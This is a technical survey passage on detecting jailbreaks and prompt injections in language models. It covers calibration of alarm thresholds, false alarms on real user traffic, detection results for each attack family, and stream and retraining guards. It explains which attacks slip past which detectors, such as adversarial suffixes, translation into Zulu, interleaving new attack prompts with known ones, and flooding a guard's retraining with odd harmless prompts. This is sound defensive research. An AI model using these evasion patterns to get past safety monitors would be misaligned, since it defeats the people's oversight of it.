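A defender of anomaly detection could reply that flagging a strange but harmless input isn't really a mistake. If an alarm leads only to a closer check, the user may notice only a short delay. Röttger and colleagues go further and say that some refusals of safe prompts may be worth accepting. In their example, a model that answers a question about staging a massacre for a television show may also answer a malicious request presented as fiction.

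This is a reasonable defence of using the detector, but it weakens the claim that the detector catches new attacks. The detector now only finds strange inputs, and the second check has to identify which of them are attacks. If that check is a classifier trained on known attacks, it may miss the new attacks that the detector was meant to catch.

The closer checks also add computing costs for the operator and delays for users. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the extra work for an agent that reads a million pieces of outside material, 1% of which contain attacks. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 pieces to a second check, and the matched probe would send 74,000. At one second each, that is about 88 hours of checking compared with 21.

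Some users wait more often than others. In the Zulu example, Zulu speakers send 2% of the harmless messages but trigger 45% of the false alarms. Someone who sends 20 messages a day in Zulu triggers about eight checks daily, while someone who sends as many in English triggers one every five days. If the second checker also handles Zulu badly, many of those delays will end in refusals.

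## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms on real traffic

A detector scores every prompt, and the operator has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. A threshold that suits one collection of harmless prompts can raise several times as many false alarms on another. Even a threshold that works as intended can produce hundreds of false alarms for every attack it catches, because attacks are rare.

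### Taking a threshold from harmless prompts

To allow 5% false alarms, the builder sets the threshold so that ten of 200 harmless calibration prompts score above it. A different 200 prompts from the same source would give a slightly different threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

A builder may want 95% confidence that the rate stays within the budget. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number of harmless examples this takes. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent examples. The true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if all m examples happened to score below the level that a share α of harmless inputs exceed. The chance of that is (1 − α)^m, and it must be no more than 5%, so

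m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm rate to guarantee | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

These are minimums, and they put the threshold so high that the detector may miss most attacks. More examples allow a lower threshold. With 100 examples and a 5% budget, Gao's rule allows one example to score above the threshold, while the simple rule allows five. With 372 examples, Gao's rule allows 11 and the simple rule allows 18. In one experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold.

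Builders also have to decide whether to measure the false alarm rate per check or per task. If an agent's monitor runs ten times during a task and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, provided the checks are independent. With 20 checks, it is about 64%. If the first alarm stops the task, users will notice the rate per task.

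Kramár and colleagues instead chose thresholds for their probes by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic. This accounts for the damage from each kind of error, but it requires labelled attacks. Someone trying to catch unknown attacks has only scores from harmless traffic.

### Why most alarms can be false

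The best-known argument about false alarms comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 1999), a paper on why intrusions are hard to detect. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags about 10,000 who are healthy.

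The same calculation applies to alarms. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

When attacks are rare, 1 − p is almost 1 and p is tiny, so f has to be tiny too. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so p is 0.00002.

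| False-alarm rate per record | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.001% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |

Losing nearly a third of the detections lowers the share of alarms that are real from 67% to 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold lowers it from 67% to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

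Axelsson acknowledged that two intrusions a day was an assumption, but later measurements show how small the share of real attacks can be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were real attacks, or roughly two to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched the rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Many of the alerts were therefore accurate, but there was no attack that anyone needed to stop.

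### From curated prompts to real users

A threshold keeps its intended false-alarm rate only if future harmless inputs resemble the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC*, their re-test from November 2026. They used four detectors that read a model's internals:

- **Manifold Trajectory Kinetics**, which tracks a prompt's nearest known neighbours from layer to layer.
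- **GradSafe**, which compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect**, which compares activations with a direction associated with refusal.
- **A supervised linear probe**, which the team trained on the 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts in Manifold Trajectory Kinetics' reference bank.

None of these detectors learns from harmless data alone, although Manifold Trajectory Kinetics comes closest, so the study doesn't show how a detector trained without malicious examples would perform.

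For comparison, the team added a detector that uses only the text. It measures perplexity over short stretches of the prompt. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. They ran all five detectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

The first thresholds came from 200 prompts in Dolly, the curated instruction set, with a budget of 5%. On other Dolly prompts, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics stayed close to 5%. With Llama 2, it caught 92.9% of attacks made with nanoGCG, a program that searches for harmful suffixes, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for GCG. The team then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users. These are the false-alarm rates:

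| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Chance could explain rates up to about 9%, because the calibration sets were small, but 16 of the 20 rates were higher. On WildChat, the other collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations had rates above 5%.

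The Dolly prompts in the reference bank can't fully explain the rise in false alarms, because perplexity uses no reference bank and its false-alarm rate still more than doubled. Curated instructions evidently differ from real messages in ways that affect very different kinds of scores.

The team checked two other explanations for the false alarms. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few hidden attacks were not inflating the rates. Setting the threshold on a ToxicChat sample as small as the Dolly one gave fewer false alarms, so the number of examples did not explain them. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

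Thresholds set on real data from the right application may still give too many false alarms. Gao trained monitors to warn when an agent was about to obey an injected instruction, then set their thresholds on some tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and tested them on others. The thresholds were meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, but it was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases) for the activation monitor and 20.0% for a monitor that used only visible information. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of the activation monitor doing that badly would have been about 0.2%.

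### Results for each attack family

The original thresholds flagged many real users' prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues set new ones on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the other 500. The new thresholds lowered the false-alarm rate of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but they also reduced its average detection rate across the twelve attack families from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

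The averages conceal enormous differences between families. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at the new threshold.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a suffix) | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
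| AutoDAN (evolves a template) | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| nanoGCG (searches for a suffix) | 0.914 / 42.9% | 0.991 / 95.2% | 0.978 / 87.6% | 0.985 / 92.2% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| IJP (jailbreaks found online) | 0.981 / 96.3% | 0.982 / 93.8% | 0.985 / 93.8% | 0.936 / 72.5% |
| JailJudge (a jailbreak benchmark) | 0.895 / 54.8% | 0.976 / 87.6% | 0.918 / 55.0% | 0.923 / 51.2% |
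| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| TAP (as PAIR, with branching attempts) | 0.944 / 80.0% | 0.975 / 92.0% | 0.955 / 82.0% | 0.946 / 82.0% |
| Persuasion, written by GPT-3.5 | 0.949 / 73.7% | 0.953 / 68.4% | 0.913 / 36.8% | 0.866 / 52.6% |
| Persuasion, written by GPT-4 | 0.951 / 68.2% | 0.958 / 72.7% | 0.940 / 59.1% | 0.867 / 47.7% |
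| Persuasion, written by Llama 2 | 0.916 / 24.3% | 0.922 / 40.5% | 0.860 / 32.4% | 0.845 / 27.0% |

Most families had 500 prompts, but the three persuasion families had only 19, 44 and 37, so their rates are rough.

AUROC was a poor guide to the detection rate. On Llama 3, the detector caught one of 500 SAA prompts despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama 2, its AUROC was slightly lower for JailJudge than for Zulu, but its detection rate was 16 times as high for JailJudge.

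With a 5% false-alarm rate, an attack triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than about 95% of harmless prompts. If the SAA scores and the harmless scores formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would mean detecting about 63% of SAA attacks at that rate. The actual SAA scores must lie mostly in a narrow band below the threshold.

Such a band can be narrow. On Llama 2, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased SAA detection from 11.4% to 100%. A builder who knew this would probably accept the extra false alarms, but could learn it only from examples of the attack. Gao found a similar gap with a different monitor on AgentDojo. The monitor's AUROC for individual attempts was 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection.

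Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement set of 850 different requests, on which the detector still caught only 11.2% of SAA prompts on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed the suffix, detection rose to 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3, so the suffix had been hiding requests that the detector would otherwise have caught. On Vicuna, detection reached only 6.7% without the suffix, so something else was also wrong there.

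### A stricter budget

The team also set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives each detector's average detection rate over the twelve families, first at 1% and then at 5%.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
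| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the highest average detection rate for any internal detector was 41.6%, achieved by the supervised probe on Llama 3. The probe also beat Manifold Trajectory Kinetics on Llama 2 and Mistral, although the probe's training data contained no jailbreaks. At a 5% false alarm rate, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics did better than the probe on every model except Llama 2. Which detector looks better therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

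Perplexity had a low average but caught every SAA prompt on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, even at a 1% false-alarm budget. On Vicuna it caught 25.2%. The best internal detector at that budget, GradSafe on Vicuna, caught 9.8% of SAA prompts, and most of the others caught none. A strange suffix is obvious in the text, so a text check can catch it even when a detector that reads activations misses it. Perplexity did much worse on fluent attacks, so it would be a useful addition to internal detectors rather than a replacement for them.

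Lowering the threshold can't fix every miss. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.090, which means it nearly always gave the attack a lower score than a harmless prompt. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics ranked SAA well on the same model, but its threshold was too high. This second problem was common. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model caught less than a fifth of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more, even though their AUROC for that family was at least 0.85. Nine combinations still had such a family when SAA was excluded, and for eight of them Zulu was one.

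The team tested models with seven or eight billion parameters that were already old at the time. A newer model may represent harmful requests more distinctly. The team also adapted HiddenDetect, and GradSafe for every model except Llama 2, so both methods may be able to perform better than they did here. With 500 harmless test prompts, a 1% rate means five false alarms, which is too few to measure the rate precisely.

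The attacks were published prompts that nobody had optimised against these detectors, and an attacker who did so would probably evade them more often. The detection rates also don't measure how much harm a detector prevents, since some of the missed prompts might not have caused any. When the team manually checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of giving usable help.

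### Why a detector of unusual inputs can miss a strange suffix

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics may not easily detect a prompt that ends in machine-generated text, even though such a prompt seems easy to flag as an anomaly. It uses only the ranks of the prompt's ten nearest harmless neighbours, and the average rank at each layer can't fall below 5.5.

On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had so few malicious neighbours that their average ranks were close to this minimum. This is unusual enough to explain the high AUROC, but many real users' prompts differ more from the usual harmless pattern. Because the averages can't go any lower, many SAA prompts probably have nearly identical patterns and scores, which would explain why a small change in the threshold can make the difference between catching almost all of them and almost none.

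To test whether the reference bank was the cause, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious prompts with prompts built like SAA, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and set a new threshold for 5% false alarms. The table gives the detection rate for SAA and then the average rate for the other eleven families. Each figure is an average over three banks, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier results.

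| Reference bank | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama 3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%. The average rank can rise from 5.5 to 205.5 if all 200 new prompts are closer to an attack than any harmless prompt is. The ordinary replacements had no such effect, so the increase in detection came from the new prompts' resemblance to SAA.

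The same change reduced detection of the other attack families by about six percentage points on Llama 3 and about seven on Vicuna. On Mistral, it cut average detection of those families from 47.2% to 9.5% and also made SAA detection worse. An operator who repairs the detector after each new attack would have to retest it on all the old ones. The repair also requires examples of the new attack, so it can't help the first time that attack appears.

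The team randomly redrew the bank's reference prompts 50 times while keeping the test prompts fixed. SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The 100% in the table of attack families therefore depended partly on which bank the developers had released.

The Llama 2 bank contained three entries with formatting errors, which often ranked near SAA prompts. Across 50 versions of the bank, SAA's AUROC tended to be higher when more of these entries were present, with a correlation of 0.83. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, so part of the detector's ability to rank SAA above harmless prompts had come from badly cleaned data.

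### A million prompts a day

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks, spread evenly over the twelve families. The detection rates are those of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics on Llama 2.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set for 1% on real users' prompts | 1% | about 12 | 10,000 | 800 |
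| Set for 5% on real users' prompts | 5% | 57 | 50,000 | 880 |
| Set for 5% on Dolly | 23.6% | about 96 | 236,000 | 2,400 |

The first two rows assume that the thresholds give exactly the intended false alarm rates. On the test prompts, the rates were 1.4% and 5.4%, which would mean about 14,000 and 54,000 false alarms.

Tightening the false-alarm budget from 5% to 1% removes 40,000 false alarms, but the chance that an alarm is real stays slightly over 0.1%. That chance depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is about 12 at either threshold. For half the alarms to be real at the stricter threshold, attacks would have to make up about 7% of all prompts.

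The results also depend on the type and number of attacks. If all 100 were SAA prompts, the detector would catch none at the 1% threshold and about 11 at 5%. With the original mix but 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, the 5% threshold would catch 5,700 attacks and raise 49,500 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be real. An operator whose service attracts many attackers might find that acceptable.

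Deployed systems can work with much lower false-alarm rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's supervised classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three versions, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries on Anthropic's own traffic. The rate on real traffic also differed from the intended one here, but it was lower, so fewer queries were refused.

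A later version flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.38% for the first generation. At 0.05%, a million queries would produce about 500 alarms, a twentieth of the number in the 1% example. The system is trained on labelled examples of a narrow range of harms, so its low rate doesn't show that a general anomaly detector could match it. Its first stage, an activation probe, flags about 5.5% of traffic, but a flag only sends the conversation to a second classifier.

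## What to do with an alarm

An operator can respond to an alarm by blocking the prompt, sending it to a slower and more accurate check, saving it for someone to review later, or using it to retrain a defence. A detector that raises too many false alarms for one of these responses may still be good enough for another. For a chatbot with a million prompts a day, the limits are roughly these:

| Response | Damage from a false alarm | Share of prompts it can flag | Alarms per day |
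|---|---|---|---|
| Block the prompt | A harmless user gets no answer | About 0.05% | 500 |
| Send it to a slower check | Computing time and a short delay | 5% to 10% | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Review it later | A reviewer's time | 0.0007%, with 50 reviews a week | 7 |
| Use it for retraining | A harmless prompt may enter the training data as an attack | Depends on who labels the prompts | – |

An alarm that blocks requests should have a false-alarm rate no higher than the one in Cunningham and colleagues' trial. They say that the first generation of classifiers saw limited use because it refused more requests and increased computing by 23%. Operators may accept more false alarms where they fear more harm. Anthropic writes that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity work, because the model's greater skill in that area requires a wider safety margin.

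A slower check can handle far more alarms. If the first detector uses c₁ compute per prompt and sends a share q of prompts to a second one that uses c₂, the average compute per prompt is c₁ + q × c₂. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second classifier's compute. Replacing the first classifier with an activation probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Nearly all the remaining compute goes to the second classifier, so doubling the false alarms would roughly double the total.

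Reviewing alarms later requires staff. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 account of monitoring its own AI agents. Researchers read about 50 cases a week, after an automated filter cuts the false alarms about 185-fold. With such a filter, 50 reviews a week could cover about 9,000 alarms, or 0.13% of the chatbot's prompts. But the filter also discards real problems, and in two of the measured cases it discarded most of them.

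A late alarm may still prevent harm if the attacker needs help for a long time. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assumes that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Reviewing the alarm the next day could interrupt that project, but it would be too late if an agent had already forwarded an invoice to a stranger.

### Persist-3

Someone using a new jailbreak often sends many prompts, and weak evidence from each can add up. Qian and colleagues designed Persist-3, published in October 2026, to watch a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm when no known attack source explains the recent ones. It works as follows:

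1. It reduces the activations for each prompt to at most 32 numbers and measures their squared Mahalanobis distance from the average of each known source.
2. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, (1 + a) / (n + 1). Here n is the number of calibration prompts from that source, and a is how many of them lie at least as far from the source's average as the new prompt does. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts do, the p-value is 0.05.
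3. It takes −log p as the evidence against that source and averages it over the last ten prompts.
4. It keeps the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
5. It raises an alarm if this lowest average reaches the threshold at three consecutive prompts.

A prompt that really comes from a source has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less for that source, and its evidence against that source averages about 1. In the main test the threshold was 2.556, which ten p-values of about 0.08 would just reach. These invented averages show how the rule works with two known sources, A and B:

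| Source of the last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Lower value | Reaches 2.556? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | No |
| All from an unseen source | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm because each of the ten prompts has a familiar source, but neither of the two sources explains all ten. Waiting for three crossings removes some of these errors and also improves detection. On short streams, Persist-3 detected 46.7% of unseen sources, while a version that needed only one crossing detected 20.7%. The single-crossing version needed a higher threshold to keep chance alarms within the same limits.

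Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn, on four models. Each test stream had 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the unseen one. They set the thresholds without using the unseen source, allowing alarms on at most 1% of streams from a single known source and 5% of streams that switched between two known sources.

Persist-3 detected the unseen source in 45.8% of the streams. SR-DKW, a competing method that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source, so SR-DKW's extra detections did not come from a looser threshold.

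Persist-3 has an advantage on long streams because each decision depends on only the last twelve prompts. In a follow-up experiment with fixed thresholds, lengthening the streams from 40 prompts to 1,000 raised the share of streams with a false alarm from 0% to 14.8% for SR-DKW, but only from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3. An operator who can't predict how long a stream will last may therefore prefer Persist-3, even though it is the weaker detector.

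Persist-3 mostly missed attacks that resembled known ones. Across the eleven methods, detection had a 0.98 correlation with how far the best-fitting known source fell short of explaining the attack. An attacker can also hide a new method among old ones. When three prompts from the unseen source alternated with three from a known source, Persist-3 raised an alarm during only 8% of the unseen stretches, compared with 45% when the stretches were twelve prompts long. It still raised an alarm at some point in 61% of the fast-switching streams.

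### Does the stream alarm stop more attacks?

Qian and colleagues also added each monitor to an existing guardrail. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. They replayed stored attacks on Llama 2 7B, 1,729 of which had originally succeeded, and counted how many the system would have escalated.

| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
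| Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The monitors escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the successful attacks. To achieve this, they escalated another 8% to 16% of the prompts. They could not have made the result worse, because they only added escalations and the replay counted every escalated attack as stopped.

Escalating prompts at random might have caught as many attacks as Persist-3 did. With Prompt Guard 2, Persist-3 caught 5.3 more successful attacks per 100 extra escalations. The guardrail alone had missed 1,228 successful attacks in streams totalling 29,200 prompts. If it let through 69% of those prompts, as it did in streams of known attacks, about six in every 100 it let through were successful attacks, so random escalation would have caught about six per 100. With Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the same rough estimate for random escalation is 9.5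 per 100, while Persist-3 caught 7.3. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether Persist-3 is better than another trigger with the same number of alarms.

Persist-3 also assumes a stream of attacks. Every known source in the experiments was an attack method and every test prompt was an attack, so the false-alarm rates don't apply to harmless users. Ordinary questions would probably set it off too, because they would match none of the attack sources. An operator would first need another detector to pick out suspected attacks, and that detector would have to catch at least some of the new ones. Persist-3 could then show that a new method was in use and that it was time to collect examples.

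### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automatically retrains a guard on the prompts that an anomaly detector flags. The researchers developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant had moved from fixed menus to a language model.

The guard is a version of GPT-2, a small, older language model, trained to label prompts safe or unsafe. Its anomaly detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's representation to the average representations of safe and unsafe prompts, and flags the prompt if both distances are large. A plainly worded harmful request is close to the unsafe average, so the detector doesn't flag it and the guard's ordinary classifier has to catch it.

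The team tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 from each of ten methods, and 954 ordinary prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, even though only 1% of the training prompts exceeded the threshold. The team tried three thresholds on the test data and reported this one as the best.

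The detector's training also included 17,176 jailbreaks as examples of what should look unfamiliar, and Yang and colleagues don't describe removing the ten test methods from that collection. They also didn't test harmless prompts in Base64 or Zulu, two of the formats the attacks used. Length could have helped the detector too, because the ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters and many jailbreak templates run to several paragraphs.

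To measure adaptation, the team took the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had caught. For each method, they kept 50 for testing and used the rest to update the guard, one prompt at a time. They made the updates with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38. Llama Guard, a larger safety classifier, needed a median of four under the same procedure. Role-play and other template attacks took the fewest updates, while Base64 and Zulu attacks took more. The guard's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, stayed near 85% on ordinary prompts throughout.

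This is fast, but the guard was updated only on attacks labelled unsafe. The ordinary prompts were in plain language, so the guard may have learned only to reject formats such as Base64. The experiment also left out the 58 jailbreaks that the detector missed, so it doesn't show whether the updated guard would catch them.

False alarms would make automatic retraining much riskier on real traffic, where attacks are rare. If 100 of a million prompts were attacks, the detector would raise about 96 correct alarms and 35,000 false ones at its measured rates. Labelling every flagged prompt unsafe would mostly train the guard to reject unusual users. An attacker could make this worse by sending many strange but harmless prompts.

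Having people label the flagged prompts first would avoid much of this damage. The labelling may be manageable if a few confirmed examples are enough to learn a new template, although reviewers would still have to find them among the false alarms. They should also add harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks, which greatly reduced false alarms in Kale and Vishwanath's probes.

### What developers report running in production

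Anthropic's production system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, uses supervised detectors at both stages. The activation probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller Claude model reads the whole exchange, and the final score is

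0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

At the rates in the trial, fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have ended in a refusal, so the first stage could raise many false alarms and most users would still get an answer.

An anomaly detector could use a similar budget, but the second classifier would never check the attacks that the detector missed. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics missed at least a quarter of attacks with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on real users' prompts. Running an anomaly detector alongside the probe and escalating whatever either one flags would be safer than replacing the probe, but it would require more second checks.

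At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and consult a language model only in between. Consulting it for about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. But it isn't safe to rely on an anomaly detector alone when its score is very high, because an extremely unusual prompt may be harmless.

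Cunningham and colleagues also had people invent attacks against their finished system, which tests its response to new attacks better than a list of published jailbreaks does. In about 1,700 hours, these testers found one attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight. The system covers a narrow range of harms, but within that range supervised detectors held up well against people trying to invent new attacks.

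In these papers, the detectors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe deploying are supervised, much as network security still relies mainly on detecting known attacks. Neither paper reports an anomaly detector in production. Some laboratories may still use one, since developers keep some defences secret.

Anthropic has other ways of finding new attacks. According to its February 2026 risk report, new jailbreaks were found through outside testers and a bug bounty, which pays people to report them. The report says the company had fixed all but the most recent ones, though the fixes had taken longer than it hoped. By October, Anthropic had also built an automated system to search for attacks and compared it with the bounties on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers.
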